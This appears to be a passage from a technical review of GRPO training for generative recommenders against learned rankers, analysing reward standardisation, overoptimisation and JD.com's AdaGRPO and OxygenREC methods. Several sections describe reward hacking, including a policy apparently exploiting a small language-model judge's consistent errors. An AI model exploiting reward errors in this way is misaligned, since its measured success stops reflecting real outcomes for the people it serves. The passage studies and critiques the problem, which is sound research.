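With only two candidates, standardising keeps only their order: the better-scored one gets +1 and the other −1, whether their scores differ by 0.5 or 0.001. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds that with larger groups, dividing by the standard deviation can change where training settles. In one test case, where the reward included a bonus for diverse answers, standardising moved the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19, and language models with 9 billion parameters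 came within 0.01 of the predicted values.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes a variant called Dr.GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the tight group, its largest advantage is 0.002, compared with 0.13 for the popular item in the table above, so noise among equally good items now has little effect. Dr.GRPO doesn't help with the underestimated target, whose advantage is still negative at −0.03.

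Dropping the division can slow training, however. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences supervises a language model. If the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce, training is slow however accurate the reward model is. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the reward to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. A reward model that orders every pair correctly can therefore train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one with well-spread scores. The theorem applies to the unstandardised objective. GRPO's division makes the updates large again, but it amplifies the noise in the scores as much as the information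 in them.

### The policy that training moves towards

The usual penalty for drift from the starting policy $\pi_0$, normally the SFT model, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. For one user, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_i \pi(i)\, r'(i) \;-\; \beta \sum_i \pi(i) \log\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi_0(i)},$$

and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, differentiate with respect to each $\pi(i)$ and add a multiplier $\mu$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1:

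$$r'(i) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi_0(i)} - \beta - \mu = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(i)$ gives

$$\pi^*(i) \propto \pi_0(i)\, \exp\!\big(r'(i)/\beta\big).$$

Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, point out that anything added equally to all of one user's rewards cancels when the probabilities are normalised. This is the same cancellation as in GRPO. For two items $a$ and $c$, the odds are

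$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(c)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(c)}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(a)-r(c)}{\beta}\Big)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{b(a)-b(c)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The last factor is the effect of the error. In the table, the ranker overestimates the popular item by 0.08 and underestimates the target by 0.18, a difference of 0.26. With $\beta = 0.1$, this error multiplies the odds of the popular item over the target by $e^{2.6}$, or about 13.5. If the SFT model gave the target three times the popular item's probability, accurate rewards would raise that ratio from 3 to about 8. The ranker's scores would instead lower it to about 0.6, making the popular item more likely than the target.

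Chen and colleagues use the same formula to show that exact policy optimisation can't lower the expected hit rate at any list length if the reward equals each item's true probability of being the user's next item. Two items can then change places only if the one moving up is more probable. If a ranker's scores replace the true probabilities, the item moving up is guaranteed only to have the higher score. The ranker can therefore improve or worsen the order only of pairs that it and the SFT model order differently, so its accuracy on other pairs doesn't affect the final order.

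A $\beta$ of 0.1 is a much stronger penalty than is used in practice. Chen and colleagues report that published Semantic-ID systems with a KL term use $\beta = 0.001$. GRPO applies it to standardised scores, which in the table differ by 2.1 between the popular item and the target. Dividing that difference by $\beta$ gives an exponent of about 2,100, so the exact optimum would recommend the top-scored item practically every time. Training stops long before that point, so the number of steps limits the policy's movement far more than the penalty does.

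### Errors on probable and improbable items

How fast an error acts depends on which item it concerns. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient with exact gradients and a single input. Each item $i$ has a logit $z_i$, the number from which the policy computes its probability. If the items share no features, the logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \pi(i)\,\big(r'(i) - V\big), \qquad V = \sum_j \pi(j)\, r'(j).$$

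Suppose the policy gives the popular item a probability of 0.60, the target 0.02, and the rest to items with a reward of 0.10. With accurate rewards, $V$ is 0.164. The target's reward is much further above $V$ than the popular item's, but the popular item's logit still grows about eight times as fast because the policy proposes it thirty times as often. The policy can therefore recommend a mediocre item for a very long time before it finds the better one. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay grows without limit as the best item's initial probability approaches zero.

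An error can even help if the ranker scores a mediocre but probable item too low, because the policy then avoids the delay that item would cause and may reach the best item sooner than it would with accurate rewards. Exposure bias probably produces such errors only by chance, since the items an SFT model already favours usually have the most feedback, and a ranker scores those most accurately.

Shang and colleagues also identify two kinds of error that generally do little damage. One is a wrong score that is below the policy's current average, because the item won't gain probability. They make an exception for the item with the highest true value, which in the table is the underestimated target. The other is a wrong score for an item that the policy rarely proposes. With the probabilities above, the ranker's errors change the growth rate of the popular item's logit by about 0.021 and that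 of the target's logit by about 0.0045, although the error on the target is more than twice as large.

This second result makes wrong scores for rarely shown items somewhat less worrying, since a policy trained on the same log will usually give those items low probability too. But the guarantee weakens exponentially with training time. It also assumes that items influence training in proportion to their probability, which isn't true of every recommender. Chen and colleagues' set-up generates 16 distinct candidates by a form of beam search and counts each equally in the update, so an item with a probability of 2% that makes it into the group has the same weight as one with 60%.

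Items also share features, so raising the probability of one item raises the probability of the codes it has in common with others. The ranker's error on a popular trainer can therefore change how often the policy recommends trainers it never sampled. Chen and colleagues show that such spillovers can be strong, though they rewarded matches with the target and used no ranker. On one dataset of office products, GRPO lowered hit@500 from 52.8% to 47.7%. The drop was largest for users whose next item had often received negative advantages in other users' groups.

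### Selection of overestimates

Policy optimisation favours high scores, and a high score can come from a good item or from a large positive error. Suppose all the candidates in a group are equally good and the ranker's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score among 50 candidates then exceeds that item's true value by about $2.25\sigma$ on average. The average excess is about $2.6\sigma$ for 128 candidates and about $3\sigma$ for the 512 that Kuaishou generates. If $\sigma$ is 2 percentage points, the top-scored item in a group of 50 looks, on average, about 4.5 points better than it is.

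Real errors are rarely independent, because a ranker scores similar items with similar parameters. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the shared part of the error does not affect which candidate scores highest, and the average overestimate for 50 candidates falls from $2.25\sigma$ to about $1.6\sigma$.

When the candidates differ in quality, part of a high score is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a normally distributed true value $X$ and an independent normal error $Z$ with mean zero:

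$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z = s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

Suppose true click rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the ranker's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points on familiar items and 4 points on unfamiliar ones. If a familiar item and an unfamiliar item both score 5 points above average, GRPO gives them the same advantage, even though the familiar item's expected true click rate is 4.7 points above average and the unfamiliar item's is only 1 point above.

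Some unfamiliar items will also have the most extreme scores. In a group of 25 familiar and 25 unfamiliar candidates of equal quality with these errors, an unfamiliar one almost always ranks first, and its score is on average about 8 points too high. Chidambaram and colleagues describe this as the main danger of learned rewards in recommendation, where a policy exploits overestimates for items with little data. In their experiments, the reward model did no better than a simple average per item.

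Xu and colleagues describe the reverse, a ranker that scores popular distractors above a rarely shown target. Either error can occur, depending on how the ranker handles items with little data. If its estimates for unfamiliar items vary freely, the ones it happens to overestimate most score highest. If it pulls those estimates strongly towards the average for similar items, no unfamiliar item scores very high, and the excellent ones rank below popular items with reliable scores. A perfectly calibrated ranker would give the policy no overestimates to select, because items scored 0.10 would be worth 0.10 on average. However, calibration on the log doesn't guarantee calibration on items that the logging policy never showed.

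Chidambaram and colleagues limit the harm from random errors with a theorem. If the errors are independent with mean zero and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the policy $\pi^*$ is worse than the starting policy by at most

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2N/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $N$ is the number of items. They derived it for noise in users' recorded feedback, but the algebra doesn't depend on where the noise comes from. For 10,000 items and $\delta = 0.05$ the limit is about $10\sigma$, and for a billion items about $14\sigma$. The slow growth with catalogue size is reassuring. The limit itself is less so, since with $\sigma$ at 2 percentage points it permits a loss of 20 points, several times a typical click rate. Errors caused by exposure bias also needn't be independent or average out to zero.

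### Random noise and repeated errors

Several recent studies find that GRPO works surprisingly well with noisy rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained language models on 374 short programming problems, using unit tests to calculate the reward. They corrupted the test results in different ways and evaluated the trained models on 90 other problems with accurate tests.

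In one version, they flipped every result in a rollout group with probability $p$. A flip reverses the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

The average update keeps its direction as long as $p$ is below one half. With $p = 0.2$, an 8-billion-parameter model scored within 1 percentage point of the 89% it reached with accurate rewards. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate loss. With $p = 0.3$, the score was 2 points lower than with accurate rewards, and at $p = 0.4$ and above it dropped substantially.

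Flipping the results of individual answers did more damage than flipping whole groups, because it changes the order within a group. At a noise rate of 10%, the same model finished at 86.3% with individual flips and 88.3% with group flips, though the 86.3% figure comes from only two training runs. Each answer's average reward was the same in both versions. Plesner and colleagues explain that standardising is non-linear, so equal average rewards needn't produce equal average advantages.

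We can infer little about a frozen ranker from these results, because the researchers drew new noise each time a problem came up. Averaging 100 independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 points. A frozen ranker that scores the same user and item 100 times makes the same error each time, so the error's effects on the policy accumulate. Plesner and colleagues say that their experiments don't model such persistent blind spots.

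They ran a closer analogue, in which a second language model judged whether each program would pass its tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 70.4% early in training and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final true score was 86.9%. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differed in more than their error rates. Still, the decline with the smaller judge is what one would expect if the policy had learned to exploit the judge's consistent errors.

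### Reward overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured that pattern systematically in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score continued to rise. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, reinforcement learning followed

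$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ are fitted constants, unrelated to the penalty above. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$. For a simpler method, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the best-scored one, the curve was $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ with its own constants. The researchers chose that formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

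More training data for the reward model raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. A larger policy gained less from training but overoptimised about as much as a smaller one. Selecting for high scores can't explain the eventual fall in gold reward if the errors are independent and normal, because under the formula in the previous part a higher score always means a higher expected true value. Some errors must therefore have been worse than random noise, for example errors that grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

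*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, showing that they can also overoptimise. The same curve fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

Recommenders start from a worse position than Gao and colleagues' policies did. Gao and colleagues trained their smaller reward models on pairs of the policy's own outputs, so the training data initially matched what the models had to score. Because a ranker learns from what an older system showed, its training data differs from the first step from what it has to score. Nobody seems to have fitted these curves to a recommender, so it is unclear how much earlier the peak would come.

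The same divergence between score and outcome appeared at JD.com. Xu and colleagues found that after 2,500 steps of GRPO alone, the ranker's average click score for the policy's top ten items rose from 0.198 to 0.216, while HR@10 fell from 11.01% to 10.39%. The share of generated codes that matched no real item rose from 0.08% to 0.89%. Adding more data to the GRPO stage made HR@10 drop sharply, so the team limited that stage to about 175,000 sequences from one week.

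### What the usual safeguards limit

KL penalties, ratio clipping and an added supervised loss are the standard protections against overoptimisation. They limit how far the policy moves or pull it back towards the logged data, but they use no information about where the ranker is wrong.

Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with different KL penalties had the same gold reward once they had moved the same distance from the initial policy, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They caution that this could depend on their training settings. In the odds formula, a larger $\beta$ weakens the effects of the error and the true difference equally. In the example, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 reduces the error's factor from 13.5 to 1.3, but it also reduces the factor by which accurate scores would have corrected the odds from 2.7 to 1.1.

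In practice the penalty also covers few items because, as Chen and colleagues note, implementations estimate it only on the rollout group. An item outside the group can therefore lose its place without adding to the penalty. Clipping may have no effect, because their set-up uses each group for a single gradient step and the ratio is then exactly 1. Where engineers take several steps per group, clipping limits each round of updates, but the next round starts from where the last one ended.

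A supervised loss adds information independent of the ranker's score, because it raises the logged target's probability whatever that score is. Suppose engineers add it to the GRPO loss with equal weight in the first example. The target's log-probability then has a coefficient of $1 - 0.40/4 = 0.90$ in the update, so the target rises despite its negative advantage. The popular item's coefficient is $1.72/4 = 0.43$, whereas accurate rewards would have made it 0.08. The supervised loss doesn't correct this excess, and it doesn't protect good items that the log doesn't record as targets.

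At JD.com, adding a supervised loss with a fixed weight to GRPO kept HR@10 at 11.06%, close to its starting value. The ranker's average click score for the top ten rose to 0.239, higher than with GRPO alone, and the share of invalid codes still reached 0.59%.

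## Reward reliability that varies from sample to sample

The usual safeguards treat every update alike. In a June 2026 study, Xu and colleagues looked for a way to tell during training which of a ranker's scores to trust. They compared JD.com's ranker with the policy it was supposed to improve, then introduced AdaGRPO, a version of GRPO that uses the ranker's scores for some histories and ignores them for the rest.

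### The target's place in two orderings

For each history in a held-out set, the researchers generated $K$ candidates by beam search and sorted them twice, once by the policy's probability and once by the ranker's score. They then compared the target's place in the two lists. If the target is 20th in the policy's list and 8th in the ranker's, the ranker has moved the target up 12 places.

A history counts as hard if the policy puts the target outside the top third, meaning below 16th place out of 50 or below 42nd out of 128. Some hard histories also pass a reliability test, which requires the ranker to put the target in the top third and items generated for other users near the bottom.

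| Histories | Candidates | Share of histories | Average place, policy | Average place, ranker | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 100% | 15.79 | 15.31 | +0.48 |
| All | 128 | 100% | 35.57 | 35.86 | −0.28 |
| Hard | 50 | 42.2% | 30.07 | 18.66 | +11.41 |
| Hard | 128 | 33.9% | 77.09 | 46.33 | +30.77 |
| Hard and reliable | 50 | 11.6% | not given | not given | +23.24 |
| Hard and reliable | 128 | 13.4% | not given | not given | +59.93 |

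Xu and colleagues conclude that the ranker adds almost nothing on average but gives strong guidance on hard histories. They describe its influence on the easy ones as "near-zero or negative". If the shares refer to the same histories as the overall averages, the effect on easy histories is far from zero. With 50 candidates, the average change $e$ on easy histories must satisfy

$$0.422 \times 11.41 + 0.578\, e = 0.48,$$

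so $e$ is about −7.5. The ranker moves the target from roughly 5th place to 13th. With 128 candidates the same arithmetic gives a loss of about 16 places, from 14th to 30th.

Much of this contrast between hard and easy histories comes from the way the researchers divided them. Suppose two teachers mark the same essays equally well but don't always agree. Among the essays that one teacher marked lowest, the other's marks will be higher on average, and this remains true if the teachers swap roles. Sorting histories by how badly the policy placed the target has the same effect. Write $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ for the target's average place under the policy and the ranker, and $p_{\text{hard}}$ and $q_{\text{hard}}$ for the averages on hard histories. The improvement with 50 candidates then splits into

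$$(\bar p - \bar q) + (p_{\text{hard}} - \bar p) - (q_{\text{hard}} - \bar q) = 0.48 + 14.28 - 3.35 = 11.41.$$

The ranker does 3.35 places worse on hard histories than on average. It looks helpful there because the policy does 14.28 places worse, and the researchers chose those histories because the policy did poorly on them.

Even a random order would seem to help on hard histories. With 50 candidates, it would put the target in place 25.5 on average, about 4.6 places better than the policy does. With 128 candidates, it would do about 12.6 places better. Random ordering would produce about 40% of the reported gain in both cases, but across all histories it would make the target's place worse by nearly 10 places out of 50.

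The rest of the gain does reflect information in the ranker's scores. On hard histories with 50 candidates, the ranker ranks the target nearly 7 places higher than a random order would, so its scores contain information about these users that the policy lacks. This is a good reason to combine the two models' orderings, but it's weaker evidence that the ranker is especially reliable on hard histories, since it ranks targets worse there than usual.

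The doubling of the gain under the reliability test is almost entirely a product of selection. Every history that passes has the target outside the policy's top third and inside the ranker's, so the improvement can't be negative. Suppose a random order replaced the ranker and we kept only the hard histories where it happened to put the target in the top 16. The target's average place would be 8.5, an improvement of about 21.6 places, compared with the 23.24 that Xu and colleagues report. For 128 candidates, the random figure is about 55.6 and the reported one 59.93. (Both calculations assume that the policy's average place in the selected histories is the same as in all hard ones.)

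These averages also seem to leave out most users. JD.com's starting policy has an HR@50 of 24.44%, so a beam of 50 misses the target about three times in four. If the researchers had counted a missed target as 51st, the average place would have been above 40, not 15.79. They presumably kept only the histories where the beam contained the target, although the training method has no such restriction.

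### How AdaGRPO selects histories

AdaGRPO trains on the supervised loss for every history and adds the GRPO loss for some of them:

$$L_i = L_{\text{SFT}}^{(i)} + \lambda\, g_i\, L_{\text{GRPO}}^{(i)}, \qquad g_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a fixed weight and $g_i$ is the gate for history $i$. When the gate is 0, the history contributes an ordinary supervised update.

To set the gate, the algorithm starts with the 50 rollouts that GRPO already needs, which the policy samples at random rather than by beam search. It adds the target to the list, whether or not the policy sampled it, and ranks all 51 entries by their log-probability under the policy. The history passes the difficulty test if the target ranks below 16th.

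The reliability test uses five distractors, which are rollouts drawn at random from other histories in the same training batch. The ranker scores the 50 rollouts, the target and the five distractors for the current user, which gives a list of 56. The target must be in the top 16 and every distractor must be below 45th place. In symbols, with $y^*$ for the target, $z_1, \dots, z_5$ for the distractors and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise,

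$$g_i = \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{rank}_\pi(y^*) > \lfloor \tau K \rfloor\big]\;\mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{rank}_r(y^*) \le \lfloor \tau K \rfloor\big]\;\mathbb{1}\big[\min_m \operatorname{rank}_r(z_m) > \lfloor \rho K \rfloor\big],$$

where $\operatorname{rank}_\pi$ is the place by the policy's probability, $\operatorname{rank}_r$ is the place by the ranker's score, $\tau = 1/3$ and $\rho = 0.9$.

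Suppose the user's next purchase was an unusual trail shoe. The policy ranks it 30th, while the ranker puts it 12th and places the other users' kettles and phone cases in the last ten places. The gate opens, so GRPO updates the policy with the ranker's scores. If the ranker had put the shoe 20th, the policy would have learned only from the supervised loss.

The difficulty test is meant to exclude groups where the policy already does well and the ranker's scores are so close that standardising them mostly amplifies noise. The reliability test is meant to exclude groups where the ranker prefers popular items to the target. In the earlier four-candidate example, the ranker scored a popular item at 0.28 and the rarely shown target at 0.12. Only the first-ranked candidate counts as the top third, and the target ranks second, so the gate would stay shut and prevent the harmful update.

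It is less clear what the difficulty test measures. If the policy's probabilities were exactly right for every user, the target would be a random draw from the same distribution as the 50 rollouts, so it would be equally likely to take any of the 51 places. It would fall below 16th in 35 cases out of 51, or about 69% of the time. Even a perfect policy would therefore fail the test on most histories, because people don't always choose their likeliest option. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty is hard to define in recommendation, where it depends on the current policy, the catalogue and the user's past.

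The distractor part of the reliability test is more informative. A random order would put all five distractors in the last 11 places about once in 8,000 attempts, so a ranker that often does this must be able to tell one user's items from another's. This is still easier than telling apart 50 candidates generated for the same user, which is the comparison GRPO relies on. Adding distractors also makes the test stricter. If each distractor independently had a 90% chance of ranking low enough, all of them would do so 59% of the time with five distractors and 35% of the time with ten. A batch full of users with similar tastes would fail more often, since one user's candidates may suit another. Xu and colleagues list this sensitivity among the method's limitations.

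### Offline results

The team trained on the same 175,000 sequences and tested on the two weeks that followed. They started from a policy that had already undergone supervised training on around 100 million sequences, and used the ranker's predicted click probability as the reward.

| Training after SFT | HR@10 | HR@50 | Invalid codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.01% | 24.44% | 0.08% |
| GRPO | 10.39% | 22.49% | 0.89% |
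| GRPO and supervised loss, fixed mixture | 11.06% | 24.14% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO, difficulty test only | 11.48% | 25.12% | 0.31% |
| AdaGRPO, both tests | 11.63% | 25.43% | 0.27% |
| AdaGRPO, both tests, best checkpoint | 12.18% | not given | at most 0.22% |

All rows except the last describe the end of training. With both tests, AdaGRPO finished 0.57 percentage points above the fixed mixture on HR@10 and produced less than half the share of invalid codes. It is the only method compared that clearly improved on the starting policy, though it still produced more than three times as many invalid codes as that policy did.

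The difficulty test alone accounts for 0.42 of the 0.57 points. The reliability test, the part aimed at errors from exposure bias, adds 0.15 points. The researchers don't report results from repeated runs or the size of the test set, so the 0.15 points could be noise.

The best checkpoint's result of 12.18% may also be partly luck, because choosing the highest of many measurements tends to favour lucky ones, and Xu and colleagues don't say that they chose the checkpoint on separate data. Performance later fell to 11.63%, losing nearly half of the improvement over the starting policy. If the decline is real, it looks like a milder form of the overoptimisation that they saw with plain GRPO.

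Two missing comparisons make it hard to attribute the gains to the gate. One is with a gate that opens at random for the same share of histories. AdaGRPO differs from the fixed mixture both in which histories receive the GRPO loss and in how many do. Since plain GRPO lowered HR@10, applying it less often might help regardless of which histories are selected. The team tuned the fixed mixture's $\lambda$ on validation data, so the mixture could have benefited from a weaker GRPO loss, but applying that loss at a small weight to every history is different from applying it at full weight to a few.

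The other missing comparison is with a model given more supervised training but no GRPO. AdaGRPO and the fixed mixture both receive supervised updates from a recent week of shopping, but the starting policy doesn't. The researchers say that JD.com's traffic changes quickly, and that extending the training window to several months consistently reduced the hit rate. Fresh supervised data may therefore improve the hit rate on its own. The fixed mixture's 11.06% doesn't rule this out, because its GRPO loss may have undone an improvement from the supervised loss. Without a model trained only on that week's targets, we can't tell whether the selected GRPO updates helped or merely did little harm.

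Xu and colleagues also divide the test histories into five equal groups by difficulty and compare AdaGRPO with the fixed mixture in each.

| Difficulty | Fixed mixture, HR@10 | AdaGRPO, HR@10 | Difference in points | Difference as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest fifth | 24.31% | 24.16% | −0.15 | −0.015 |
| Second fifth | 12.83% | 12.90% | +0.07 | +0.007 |
| Third fifth | 8.47% | 8.64% | +0.17 | +0.017 |
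| Fourth fifth | 5.21% | 5.38% | +0.17 | +0.017 |
| Hardest fifth | 2.48% | 2.49% | +0.01 | +0.001 |

The printed differences are too small by a factor of ten. A bigger problem is that the hit rates don't match the overall results. The groups are of equal size, so their averages should equal the overall rates, but they come to 10.66% for the fixed mixture and 10.71% for AdaGRPO. That is a gain of 0.05 points, compared with 0.57 in the main results, so the two tables can't both describe the same models on the same test set.

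The researchers interpret the larger differences in the third and fourth groups as a sign that the gate works as intended, changing little where the policy is already confident or the target is out of reach. They call this diagnostic evidence, not a full validation. Given the discrepancy, it adds little support for their interpretation.

### Live tests

JD.com tested the fixed mixture on live traffic from 1 to 15 March and AdaGRPO from 24 to 31 March. Asterisks mark results that Xu and colleagues report as significant at the 5% level.

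| Change against production | Fixed mixture | AdaGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Effective item page views | +0.09% | +0.43%* |
| Strict item page views | +0.14% | +0.35%* |
| User click-through rate | −0.09% | +0.27%* |
| Dwell time | +0.01% | +0.23%* |
| Product categories shown | +0.14%* | +0.25%* |
| Product categories clicked | +0.16%* | +0.28%* |

The researchers warn against comparing the columns directly, because each test had its own control group and the production system may have changed between tests. The fixed mixture might have done better at the end of March, or AdaGRPO worse at the beginning. The second test does show that the complete AdaGRPO model did better than the system in production at the time. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gate, because the production system was not the same model with the gate removed.

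The fixed mixture raised the ranker's average click score for the top ten items by about a fifth offline, but live click-through didn't measurably improve. The policy had learned to raise the ranker's score in ways that didn't produce a proportional increase in users' clicks.

Neither test's reported results include purchases, and an eight-day test can't detect slower effects on users. Xu and colleagues call for further tests across user groups, levels of item popularity and catalogue ages. No other team appears to have published a replication by early October 2026.

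### The target as a check on the ranker

AdaGRPO uses the ranker's score for a 51st item, the target, to determine whether to trust its scores for 50 candidates. This makes sense if the ranker's errors depend mainly on the user. For example, a ranker that lacks a feature that matters for pensioners may order all of a pensioner's candidates badly, and a low score for the target would be a sign of this. But the target's score doesn't reveal errors specific to other items. A good score for a familiar pair of running shoes doesn't show whether the ranker has overestimated a new pair that nobody has seen.

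The target is nearly always an item the platform exposed, so the reliability test mostly checks the ranker on items with some feedback in the log. Many of the candidates whose probabilities GRPO changes have no logged feedback. It is also unclear whether the ranker's training log included the week from which the team took its 175,000 sequences. If it did, the ranker may score a target highly because it was trained on that click.

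The gate protects some rarely shown targets from harmful updates. If the ranker scores such a target too low, the history usually fails the reliability test, and the supervised loss alone raises the target's probability. But the gate also concentrates reinforcement learning on users whose choices the ranker already predicts well. Suppose 30% of hard histories have a rarely shown target, and the reliability test passes 10% of those and 40% of the others. Rarely shown targets then make up only about 10% of the histories that contribute a GRPO loss.

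Overestimated candidates can get through the gate more easily because it doesn't check scores above the target's, which affect the policy most. Suppose the ranker correctly scores the target at 0.30 and 48 other candidates at 0.10, but gives a poor item 0.90 instead of 0.10. The target ranks second, within the top 16. If the policy had ranked the target low and the distractors score low, the gate opens. The poor item then receives an advantage of about +6.8 and the target +1.6, whereas with accurate scores the target would have received +7.0.

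A more direct test of the gate's logic would set the gate with one target per user, then measure the ranker's accuracy on items the same user responded to later. If the ranker scores those later items more accurately for histories that pass the gate than for histories that fail, the target is a useful check. Some of the later items would have to come from random exposure so that the test covers items outside the old system's choices.

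Standard GRPO exploited the ranker when given more training data. The published results don't show whether AdaGRPO's gate prevents reward hacking in larger runs or whether the small dataset was the main reason for AdaGRPO's results. Xu and colleagues say that a robust remedy is "still under development" and list longer training for AdaGRPO as an open problem.

### Using the target's score as a threshold

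Another JD.com system uses the target to filter candidates within a group rather than to filter whole histories. *OxygenREC* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single generative model that serves several parts of the JD.com app. Its reward combines a ranker's score with rewards for valid codes, relevance and variety. The engineers argue that with so many components, a candidate can get an above-average reward without being good.

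Their rule compares each candidate's reward $R_k$ with the target's reward $R^*$:

$$A'_k = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_k > 0 \text{ and } R_k < R^*, \\ A_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training no longer raises the probability of a candidate that scores above the group average but below the target. Candidates that score above the target keep their positive advantages, and negative advantages don't change. Hao and colleagues say this mitigates reward hacking.

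The rule depends on the ranker's score for the target, so it is weakest when the ranker underestimates that item. In the earlier four-candidate group, accurate scores would be 0.30 for the target and 0.20 for the popular item, and the rule would remove the popular item's small advantage of +0.30. With the ranker's actual scores, 0.12 and 0.28, the popular item is above the threshold and keeps its advantage of +1.72, while the target keeps its negative advantage. AdaGRPO's gate would have blocked this update. In the 50-candidate example, neither method would have stopped the push towards the overestimated item, because that item scores higher than the target.

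GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so removing some of the positive ones leaves a net push to lower the probability of the generated candidates. Kuaishou's engineers blamed such pressure for the loss of valid codes in OneRec. OxygenREC is protected against showing invalid codes because it blocks every code sequence outside the permitted item pool during generation.

Hao and colleagues introduced the threshold together with another change to GRPO. Instead of clipping the ratio $w$ between the new and old probabilities, they let an update's influence fade smoothly as $w$ moves away from 1. The weight on the gradient is

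$$4\,p\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c(w-1)}},$$

where the constant $c$ can differ between positive and negative advantages. With $c = 1$, the weight is 1 at $w = 1$, about 0.79 at $w = 2$ and 0.07 at $w = 5$.

The combined method reached an HR@10 of 65.95% in one part of the app when policy-generated candidates scored by the ranker made up a third of the training data. This compared with 62.15% for GRPO and 62.88% for GSPO, a variant that calculates the ratio for the whole code sequence. Using equal constants for positive and negative advantages gave the same 65.95%, so separate constants don't explain the improvement. The published comparisons don't test the threshold alone, so the improvement may come from the smooth weighting, the threshold or both.

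In live tests, OxygenREC raised order volume by 1.5% to 8.0% across six parts of the app. The tests compared the whole new system, including its new item codes and language-model instructions, with JD.com's previous one, so they can't show whether the threshold made the rewards more reliable.

### Difficulty and the policy's confidence

Researchers selected training samples by difficulty in mathematical reasoning before they did so in recommendation. For a math problem, the share of correct attempts measures how hard the problem is for the current model, and GRPO provides no learning signal if all attempts succeed or all fail. Xu and colleagues cite one study that found clean gradients only at intermediate difficulty and another that reported up to 47% more improvement from GRPO on hard examples. They point out that such methods rely on the reward staying accurate on the samples they favour.

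When the reward is for matching the target, a history whose rollouts all miss it produces no update, just like a mathematics problem that no rollout solves. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* calls such a history unreachable. It wastes computation but does no damage. A ranker gives different scores to candidates that all miss the target, so every hard history produces an update, including those for which the ranker's order is wrong.

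Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation*, use the policy's own probabilities to vary the reward and the weight of each history. The target gets a reward of 1. The other candidates share a total penalty of 1 in proportion to their probability under the policy:

$$r_k = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ contains all the candidates that aren't the target. The idea is that a confident mistake deserves a larger penalty than a tentative one.

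This reward creates an update even if every candidate misses the target. Suppose four wrong candidates have probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. Their rewards are −0.50, −0.25, −0.125 and −0.125, and GRPO turns these into advantages of about −1.6, 0, +0.8 and +0.8. The update flattens the distribution by lowering the probability of the most likely item and raising the probabilities of the two least likely. That may preserve variety among the candidates, but the log contains no evidence that those two items are better. The item with the largest penalty may also be one the user would have liked but didn't choose that time, or never saw.

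Fan and colleagues then weight each history's GRPO loss by

$$\lambda(x) = a + (1-a)\,\frac{\operatorname{rank}(y^*)}{K-1},$$

where $\operatorname{rank}(y^*)$ counts from 0 for the policy's first candidate, and $a$ between 0 and 1 sets the minimum weight. With 16 candidates and $a = 0$, a history with the target in fourth place gets a weight of 0.2. If the beam misses the target altogether, the weight is 1. AdaGRPO's difficulty test makes the same kind of distinction with a single cut-off.

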